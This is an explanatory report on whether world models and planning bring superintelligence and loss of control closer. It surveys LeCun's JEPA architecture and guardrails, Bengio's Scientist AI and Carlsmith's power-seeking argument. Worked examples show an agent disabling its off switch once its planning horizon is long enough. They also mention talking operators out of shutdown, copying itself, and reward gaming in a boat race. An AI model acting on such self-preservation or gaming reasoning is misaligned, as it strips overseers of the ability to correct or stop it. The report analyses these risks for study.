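# Whether world models and planning make superintelligence and loss of control more likely

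## What world models, planning, agency and loss of control mean

An AI system's world model is whatever it uses to predict how the world will change, especially in response to its own actions. Planning means using these predictions to compare the likely results of several courses of action and choose the one whose result best meets a goal. The best-known AI systems today are language models, neural networks that companies train to predict text and then often train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Some researchers think these systems lack a proper world model and the ability to plan with one, and are trying to build systems that have both.

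Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, left to build world models at his start-up AMI Labs and regards language models as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Quebec, is far more worried. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems which plan, act and pursue goals on their own could escape human control irreversibly. The safer kind of AI they propose also contains a world model, so the disagreement is not simply about whether to build world models.

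Their dispute contains three questions that are easy to confuse: whether planning over a world model brings superintelligence nearer, whether it makes an AI system harder to control, and whether a world model is dangerous by itself, when nothing acts on its predictions. Someone can answer yes to one and no to another. For example, they might believe that planning leads to superintelligence but that people would stay in charge of it, or that planning is dangerous but a world model alone is harmless.

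### World models

In its strictest form a world model is a transition function:

P(next state | current state, action)

This is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the system's action. The state describes whatever matters to the task. For a delivery robot, it might include the robot's position, its battery charge and which doors are open. For the action "drive forward two metres", the function assigns probabilities to several next states, since a wheel may slip or a person may step out of a doorway. The function can be applied again to its own output to predict two steps ahead, then three, but errors accumulate.

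A representation of the present state alone has no transition function. A floor plan, for example, shows where the lift is but not what happens after someone presses the button. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates observation (the camera image), state (what the system infers about the situation from many images) and dynamics (how the state changes, often in response to actions). The transition function describes the dynamics.

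A video generator can fall short in a different way, by continuing a clip of a corridor convincingly but offering no way to find out what would happen if the robot turned left instead of right. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that people call video generators world models if their footage scores well for realism, even when the generators have no notion of action, yet may dismiss a small model that supports effective planning as not general enough. The survey proposes calling systems that forecast the results of actions "predictive world models" and systems that produce realistic sensory data "generative world simulators." Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), notes that a robot gains little from a predicted future that looks right but doesn't match the action it is considering. Most of the models that survey covers generate video, so a video generator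 can still be useful for planning, provided its predictions change correctly when the action changes.

Papers from 2026 use the term "world model" more loosely than any of the above. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines a world model broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from state to state, and argues that prediction should serve understanding. It also discusses a scheme by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that sorts world models into renderers, which produce images; simulators, which predict changes of state; and planners, which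 propose actions. The definition that *OpenWorldLib* (2026) treats as typical includes a reward model, which predicts how well an action scores.

Under these last two usages, nobody can sensibly ask whether a world model is dangerous by itself, because either a planner counts as one kind of world model or the world model already contains a score for good and bad outcomes. The three jobs are therefore best kept apart. The world model predicts, the objective scores, and the planner searches for the action with the best score.

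A system can also have an implicit world model, meaning predictive knowledge that is not held in a separate component. Text on the internet describes many events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu suggests that a network may learn some of the world's dynamics by learning to predict that text. How much of this knowledge language models have must be tested by experiment.

"Common sense", a term that comes up often in this debate, refers to the breadth of a world model. A robot could learn one building's corridors in precise detail and still not know that a box slides off a tilted tray. Common sense consists of everyday regularities that help a system predict what will happen in situations it has never met: objects persist when they pass out of sight, solid things do not pass through one another, and events have causes. The Shanghai team thinks that ordinary internet video contains a great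 deal of this knowledge, and that extracting it from the pixels is the central difficulty. Common sense, so described, makes the transition function more accurate across more situations but does not include any goals.

### Planning

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel from a loading bay to an office across the site by one of three routes. Its world model predicts how each trip would go. Its objective, also called a cost function, turns each prediction into a score. The score is the expected number of minutes plus 20 points for a spoiled parcel, and lower scores are better.

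| Route | Minutes if all goes well | What may go wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 6 | 1 chance in 2 of a crowd, which adds 8 minutes | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Service corridor | 8 | 1 chance in 10 of a locked door, which adds 10 minutes | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Courtyard | 7 | 1 chance in 5 that rain spoils the parcel | 7 + 4 = 11 |

The planner picks the service corridor and the robot sets off. Four minutes in, its camera shows that the door is locked, so the planner scores the remaining routes again from the robot's current position. Going back and through the lobby scores 4 + 10 = 14, and going back and through the courtyard scores 4 + 11 = 15. The robot turns round and takes the lobby, which has the lower score. Planning is this repeated cycle of predicting outcomes, scoring them, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking the result.

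In Zhu's general form, a policy is a rule that maps the system's task and its observations so far to an action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over T steps, where the reward r(state, action) is a cost with its sign reversed. T is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the system plans or collects reward.

Each ingredient can change the robot's behaviour independently of the others. If the world model has never learned that rain spoils cardboard, it predicts that parcels will stay undamaged in the courtyard. The route scores 7, the robot takes it, and one trip in five ends with a ruined parcel. If the robot instead has the correct model but its objective lacks the 20-point penalty, it predicts the ruined parcels accurately but still takes the courtyard, because the score ignores them. The behaviour is identical in both cases, but more data about rain would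 fix only the faulty model. The faulty objective is an instance of what Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. Much of the argument over whether better world models make AI safer depends on which of these faults people expect to meet.

Lengthening the planning horizon can also lead a system to pursue instrumental goals, which it seeks because they help with other goals. Suppose the robot can take a three-minute detour to the porter's desk and ask for the corridor door to stay open all day, which saves one expected minute per trip. For a single delivery, the detour loses two minutes overall, so the planner rejects it. Over a day of ten deliveries, it saves seven minutes, so the planner sends the robot to the porter first. Opening the door has become an instrumental goal, although the robot's objective doesn't mention doors. An open door is harmless, but the worry about advanced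 AI concerns instrumental goals that aren't, such as staying switched on. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to keep a system from working out complex and dangerous plans.

The robot and the architecture that LeCun proposes are both explicit planners, because each has a separate world model, a separate objective and a search over actions. Planning can also be implicit. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches through a tree of possible moves with a neural network that has learned something like planning in training and so can propose a move immediately. The difference matters for control because an engineer can read an explicit planner's objective, while an implicit planner has no separate objective to read.

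### Agency and superintelligence

An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if a programmer makes one category count double. On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals of its own. Developers typically add goal-directedness through later training, and even without that training, anyone can use the model in a goal-directed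 way by writing a goal into its input.

Bengio and colleagues make the strong claim that an AI system needs all three components to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would mitigate most loss-of-control risks. In the robot, the world model and the search supply the intelligence, the wheels are affordances and the score provides the goal. Without wheels, the system can still display its chosen route to a human courier, and it keeps some affordance because the courier may follow the advice. They acknowledge that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who talk to it. Without the score, the system only reports how long each route would take and how often parcels get wet, and somebody else chooses. It is then a non-agentic predictor, which answers questions about the world and pursues no goal in it. GraphCast, a weather model,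 is an existing example that forecasts hundreds of atmospheric variables by repeatedly predicting the next state from the last. The Shanghai team declines to call it agentic because it selects no interventions.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bengio and colleagues set a lower bar, using the word for systems "superior to humans". A program that beats every human at Go does not qualify under either definition, because both require breadth. Bengio and colleagues also expect progress to stay uneven, with superhuman skill in some domains and weakness in others, so there may be no single moment when a system becomes superintelligent. Neither definition mentions a world model, a planner or a goal, so people can disagree about whether reaching superintelligence requires explicit planning and whether a superintelligence would have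 to be an agent.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, reserves the term for cases where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could regain that ability. An agent that evades its operators for a weekend before they shut it down would arguably meet the European definition but not the report's.

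The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, such as by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Somebody may have designed or instructed them to do so, or the behavior may be unintended; researchers have focused mostly on the unintended case. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms in its definition. Active loss of control requires a system that can carry out a long course of action against opposition,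 but good planning may be enough for the passive form, since people delegate most readily to systems that have worked well for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that active loss of control depends on whether AI systems can undermine control, whether they have a propensity to do so, and whether people deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do harm. These three factors correspond fairly closely to intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. According to the report, experts disagree about the risk because they disagree about how each factor will develop.

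Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a scale on which a small incident and the end of humanity would not share a name. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature along two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

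- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark out national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, though possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, and their chart uses economic impact as a stand-in for both axes. They also leave human disempowerment out of scope, so a slow, passive loss of control has no obvious place on the scale. The scale is still useful for reading reports of AI agents that misbehave, because an event can be a real loss of control for the engineers on duty but count as a deviation on the scale.

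Control is also different from alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. The paper treats alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might contain a system whose objectives are wrong. For example, a robot with a bad cost function is misaligned but still under control if its emergency stop works.

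### Four positions

LeCun and those who share his view hold that world models and planning are the step that language models are missing, and that the resulting machines can be kept under control with guardrails, which are constraints that block harmful plans before the system carries them out. A second group, which draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, expects a capable planner with a good world model to seek power and resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues hold that understanding the world is safe and that agency is the source of danger, so they propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. A fourth group doubts that better planning, with or without guardrails, would give an AI system nearly as much power over events as the argument about loss of control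 assumes.

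## The view that world models and planning are the missing step and can be kept under control

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He is working towards that goal and sees no cause for alarm, because people would write the objectives that such machines plan to achieve.

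### Why he thinks language models fall short

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems, which were still far less reliable than people after millions of simulated trials and large amounts of data from expert drivers. He attributes the difference to the world model the teenager already has. She knows that a car skids if it takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't have to learn this by crashing.

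Infants build this model mostly by watching. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) reports that between their second and sixth months, babies grasp that hidden objects still exist, and that at around ten months they start to understand gravity and inertia. A language model learns from text, which is unlikely to describe everything that people and animals can try out in the physical world. In July 2026, according to Dina, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

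This comparison is strongest for physical skills and weaker for work that people do entirely in symbols. LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where reasoning more or less consists of manipulating symbols, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. In other areas, he thinks language models' fluency misleads people. They "fool us into thinking they are smart", he said in a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

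In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he also named four abilities that he considers essential to intelligence and largely missing from language models: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He objects that a language model works within a limited window of text and learns nothing lasting from new experience, as The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* summarises it. He also objects that a pure language model produces one likely word after another without searching through different answers and comparing where they would lead.

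LeCun concedes that some newer systems do search. They generate many candidate answers, and a second network scores them and keeps the best, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. Part of his case therefore applies to a simpler kind of system than the ones companies now sell. He also argues that the training companies add can't cover every situation. Companies pay experts to supply good answers, but people can ask an unlimited number of questions, so a system will eventually get one unlike anything in its training and produce nonsense. He argues that a world model would let it work out what happens in situations it wasn't trained for.

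### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is arithmetical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and an answer that has gone off course never comes back. The probability that it is still on course after n steps is then

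(1 − e)ⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, e is 0.01. The answer has about a 50% chance of still being on course after 69 steps and about a 37% chance after 100.

Critics usually dispute the assumption that an answer never recovers from an error. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the error. The probability of being on course then levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task goes on.

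| Steps | On course, with no recovery | On course, with a 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |

The reply has limits, because a system can't take back an email, restore a file that has no copy, or repair an error that it never notices. Errors are easier to catch in programs and proofs because a computer can run the program or check the proof, and LeCun accepts that systems can rate their own output there. So the argument shows only that systems built on language models will fail at long tasks unless they recover from errors often enough, and we need experiments to find out how often they do.

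The formula also applies to LeCun's own proposal, because a world model's errors accumulate in the same way when it predicts many steps ahead. His planner deals with this by carrying out only the first action or two, checking the result and planning again, which is also a form of error correction.

### The 2022 architecture

LeCun presented his design as a position paper and claimed no priority for most of the ideas in it. His contribution was to assemble them into a single system with these modules:

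- Perception turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The intrinsic cost gives each state a number for how bad it is, and LeCun compares it to pain and hunger. Engineers write it, and training cannot change it.
- The trainable critic learns from experience to predict the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. It might learn that a low battery far from the charger usually ends badly, which saves the system from simulating the whole afternoon.
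- The actor proposes series of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The short-term memory stores states and the costs that went with them, and the critic trains on these records.
- The configurator prepares all the other modules for the task at hand. It can, for instance, direct a delivery robot's perception towards doors and adjust how much each part of the cost counts.

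The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is one term of the intrinsic cost, such as a penalty for overheating, and each TC is a term the critic has learned. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

To plan, the actor proposes actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts each next state from the current state and action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), and the cost module adds up C(s[t]) over all the predicted states. LeCun makes every module differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change in any action would raise or lower the total cost. The actor uses this to adjust the actions until the total is low enough, then carries out the first action and starts again. Engineers have used this procedure, model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns the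 world model and part of the cost.

LeCun calls this Mode-2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thought. Mode-2 is laborious, and the system can plan only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. The system can therefore train a policy to imitate the actions it has planned. In Mode-1, this policy chooses an action directly from the current state, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

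### Why JEPA predicts descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun wants the world model to learn largely from video, which is much harder to predict than text. A language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to calculate a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video.

A network that predicts a single frame has a different problem. Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, so that a pixel in the left-hand corridor will be either 1 (person) or 0 (empty floor). If the network predicts p for that pixel, its expected squared error is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest when p = ½. It therefore shows a half-transparent person in each corridor, which matches neither possible outcome. Dawid and LeCun say this averaging is why predicted images are blurry.

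LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It uses two encoders, networks that turn raw input into abstract numerical descriptions. One processes the video so far, the other processes the video that comes next, and a predictor learns to estimate the second description from the first. The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driving system that can anticipate what nearby cars will do and ignore the leaves on roadside trees. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. If several futures are plausible, an extra input called a latent variable selects among them. For the person at the junction, one value would give the left turn and another the right.

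Both encoders can trivially satisfy this kind of training by producing the same constant for every input. Every prediction is then perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, the training favours descriptions that contain as much information as possible about the video while still being easy to predict. It also restricts the latent variable, because otherwise the predictor could take the whole answer from it.

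Abstract prediction is also faster. One JEPA that plans robot movements takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

A long task needs predictions at more than one level of detail. Meta AI gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The path of her hands over the next ten minutes is impossible to predict, but it is easy to predict that she will mix the batter, ladle some into the pan and flip the crêpe. LeCun therefore stacks JEPAs, so that the lower level predicts the near future in detail and the upper level predicts further ahead with less detail.

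The upper level of the planner first searches for a series of abstract steps that scores well on the system's objective. Each step sets a condition for the lower level, such as "the ingredients are properly mixed". The lower level then searches for movements that would meet that condition, and the system carries out the first movement before it plans again. This hierarchical planner was a proposal in 2022, when LeCun called designing and training world models arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the following decades.

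### Control through written objectives

LeCun treats the world model as a safety feature. An agent that can't predict the results of its actions can avoid bad ones only by luck or habit, and he told Gamble that learning to predict consequences is the only way to build a reliable agent. In a January 2026 interview in Davos, he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026).

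LeCun makes a stronger claim about control, which is that a system with his architecture can only act by minimising an objective that people write. A language model's behaviour, by contrast, comes out of its training, and developers adjust it by rating its answers. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him telling Newsweek that these systems can be given goals and that, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

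Guardrails are additional objectives. Meta AI lists violating hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things that raise the intrinsic cost. The delivery robot chose the service corridor, which scored 9, over the lobby, which scored 10, because lower scores are better. Suppose its engineers add a penalty of 1,000 points multiplied by the predicted chance of hitting someone. If the world model predicts a chance of 1 in 100 in the corridor and close to zero elsewhere, the corridor now scores 19 and the robot takes the lobby. The engineers didn't have to list every dangerous manoeuvre. LeCun considers this simpler and more robust than programming each behaviour, because the system can adapt its plan to conditions nobody foresaw.

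A guardrail of this kind is only as reliable as the prediction it acts on. If the world model wrongly predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, the corridor scores 9.1 and the robot takes it. LeCun can reasonably reply that better world models would make such mistakes rarer.

He also insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can push the system towards bad behaviour. Other parts of his design weaken that protection. The configurator sets the weights on the terms of the intrinsic cost, so a guardrail would stop working if its weight fell to zero, even if nobody had rewritten it. Engineers could prevent the configurator from changing those weights, but the system would still choose plans partly by the critic's learned scores, which may be wrong. Once the system has turned a skill into a Mode-1 policy, it acts without using the cost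 at all.

The promise that such a machine can only accomplish its written goals therefore holds strictly only for plans that it works out in full, with fixed weights and no help from the critic. Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet settled how to train the critic or build the configurator. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also objects that nobody knows how to specify an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable system behave well.

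### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence does not itself produce a wish for power. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence is a means of reaching a goal that has to come from something else. This matters because written objectives would offer little reassurance if intelligence itself produced a wish for power.

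Natural selection gave animals instincts to survive and reproduce. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain social dominance, which is why people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals people set.

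Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

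The examples make a good case that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate. They don't rule out a machine that seeks power as an instrumental goal, which is what Bostrom and Russell fear. A machine could do this without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal it can't achieve once someone switches it off. LeCun's architecture also deliberately gives robots something close to a survival instinct, since the intrinsic cost may include penalties for damage and low energy reserves. He would answer that engineers choose those penalties and can keep them small.

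Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon, think it may displace many workers and widen inequality, and mention failures in systems that lives depend on. Even in their worst case, a world war fought by superintelligent robots, the robots remain under human command.

### AMI Labs and the pace of progress

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded the Paris-based company AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, where he is executive chairman. AMI's stated aim is to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, which the Observer describes as the largest seed round in European start-up history. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said AMI is starting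 with fundamental research and cannot release a product in three months.

Outsiders have little to judge it by so far. Financial Express reported in March that AMI would prioritize releasing open-source code. But by September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an apparently automated digest of a TechCrunch article, described the company as highly secretive about its progress.

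Researchers have continued to publish academic work on the 2022 proposal. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-authored, aims to make JEPA training stable when the whole system learns together from raw pixels. *H-JEPA* (2026) applies the hierarchical part of the proposal to planning from images. The tasks in this research are still small. Those in *LePlanner* (2026), a paper on controllers for world models, include getting through a doorway, pushing and handling objects, and moving a jointed arm into a given position. Success at these tasks would show that the method can work, but not whether it leads to human-level intelligence.

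LeCun's own forecasts are hopeful but hedged. *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025) excerpts an April 2025 interview in which he said that if his approach could be made to work within three to five years, it would give "a much better paradigm for systems that can reason and plan". At a conference in June 2026, he said that AMI's work could lead to systems that anticipate the results of their actions, plan, reason and "perhaps" reach human intelligence, though not next year. He also allowed that better language models could be a slow path forward, according to the Observer. In March he had said they would not lead to human-level intelligence at all.

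Yann LeCun expects AI progress to be gradual. On 12 October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that present systems were not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, iNews24). He argued that AI improves bit by bit in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule over people. He rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, and said that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. In a 2025 session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he made a similar comparison and described future systems as safe by construction, with guardrails built in.

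The comparison with aircraft relies on gradual progress as much as on good design. Engineers made flying safe over decades by investigating crashes and fixing their causes. They could fix a badly written cost function the same way if the first machines that had one were too weak to do much damage or to resist the repair. If a machine became able to resist before anyone noticed the fault, the engineers might not get a chance to fix it.

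## The view that a capable planner with a good world model would seek power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine could resist repair even if its engineers gave it nothing like a survival instinct, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its options open and gains resources. A planner that predicts the results of its actions well enough will find plans that include these steps and choose them because they score well. It doesn't need the drive to dominate that Zador and LeCun say machines lack.

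### Why different goals lead to the same means

Bostrom's claim is known as instrumental convergence, because many different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a list that goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom:

- Self-preservation helps because a robot that someone has switched off delivers no parcels.
- Keeping its present objective helps because a robot whose engineers reprogram it to sweep floors delivers no parcels either.
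- Better cognitive abilities help a system find better plans.
- Better technology lets it do more with what it has.
- More resources, such as money, computing power or energy, make more plans possible.

The first two make control most difficult, because people usually deal with a faulty machine by switching it off or changing what it does.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers the objection that most people are clever planners but don't spend their lives seeking power. He replies that power is usually hard for them to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He accepts that people's ethical limits are also part of the explanation.

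An experiment at OpenAI shows how a system can come to seek resources it wasn't rewarded for having. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to build barriers from the blocks, and later to lock away the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb over. Carlsmith adds that it isn't clear how much these agents planned. Training may simply have reinforced moves that worked.

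### A planner with an off switch

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each day it works. Each morning, before it starts, there is a 1% chance that someone shuts it down for good. The agent can instead spend its first two days disabling its off switch, earning nothing. For simplicity, assume that nobody shuts it down during those two days and that nobody can afterwards.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score over T days is

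0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵀ = 99 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ)

If it disables the switch, it scores T − 2.

| Horizon | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4.85 | 3 |
| 20 days | 18.03 | 18 |
| 30 days | 25.8 | 28 |
| 365 days | 96.5 | 363 |

The break-even point is about 20 days. The agent's objective and world model are the same in every row, and only the horizon changes.

If the agent's world model did not include the switch, the agent would predict 365 points for a year of ordinary work and no benefit from spending two days on anything else, so it would go to work. It would be safe in this respect because its model omits the switch. More data about the building would make the model more accurate, but would also reveal what the switch does. LeCun expects better world models to make guardrails more reliable, and they may well, but the same improvement can also enable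 a planner to find a way to escape correction.

Engineers could add a guardrail of the kind LeCun proposes by penalizing the agent for disabling the switch. For a horizon of one year, the penalty would have to be more than about 267 points, and for five years more than about 1,724, because the benefit of staying on grows with the horizon. A big enough penalty stops the agent from disabling the switch, but not from talking its operators out of using it or copying itself to another computer, unless the objective covers those plans as well.

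### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith limits his argument to systems that meet three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

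Agentic planning is what this report calls planning, and strategic awareness is having a world model that includes the planner's own situation. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it uses plans to choose its own actions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links strategic awareness to a more specific precondition, situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use.

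Carlsmith asks only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict its actions by treating it as one. His conditions don't require a separate world model or an explicit search, so an implicit planner could be as dangerous as an explicit one.

His argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. He assigns each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

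| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them, once in use, seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
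| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and warns that long chains of premises can be misleading. For instance, people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the total as premises are added. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises were false.

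The chain also shows roughly how much his estimate depends on planning and world models. If the first two premises were certain, meaning that strategically aware planners were feasible and developers had strong reasons to build them, his 2021 figure would rise from about 5% to about 10%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether developers can build such systems that don't seek power, and whether people can contain the ones that do.

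### Where the wrong objective would come from

The third premise depends on faulty objectives, and Carlsmith describes two ways they arise. The first is that developers often have to reward a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want. For example, developers who wanted an AI system to finish a boat race gave it points for hitting green blocks on the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

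A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and then go to the wrong place when the arrow is somewhere else. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In the design LeCun favours, engineers write part of the cost function. That part avoids this problem, though it may still be a poor proxy for what the engineers want. The design also includes a trainable critic, which learns its scores from experience and so could misgeneralize in the same way.

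Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such failures would become catastrophic. Most of the well-known examples involve very simple systems. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Thorstad presented this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. He argues that a system that understands human values that well is unlikely to take an instruction so literally.

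This reply conflates two problems that Carlsmith had already separated. A highly capable system would probably understand what people want, because that is useful for all kinds of tasks. Developers also have to make the system pursue what people want, and a system can know that its users would object to a plan without giving their objection any weight. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence about what a future planner would do if a harmful plan scored well on its objective.

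### The power-seeking theorem

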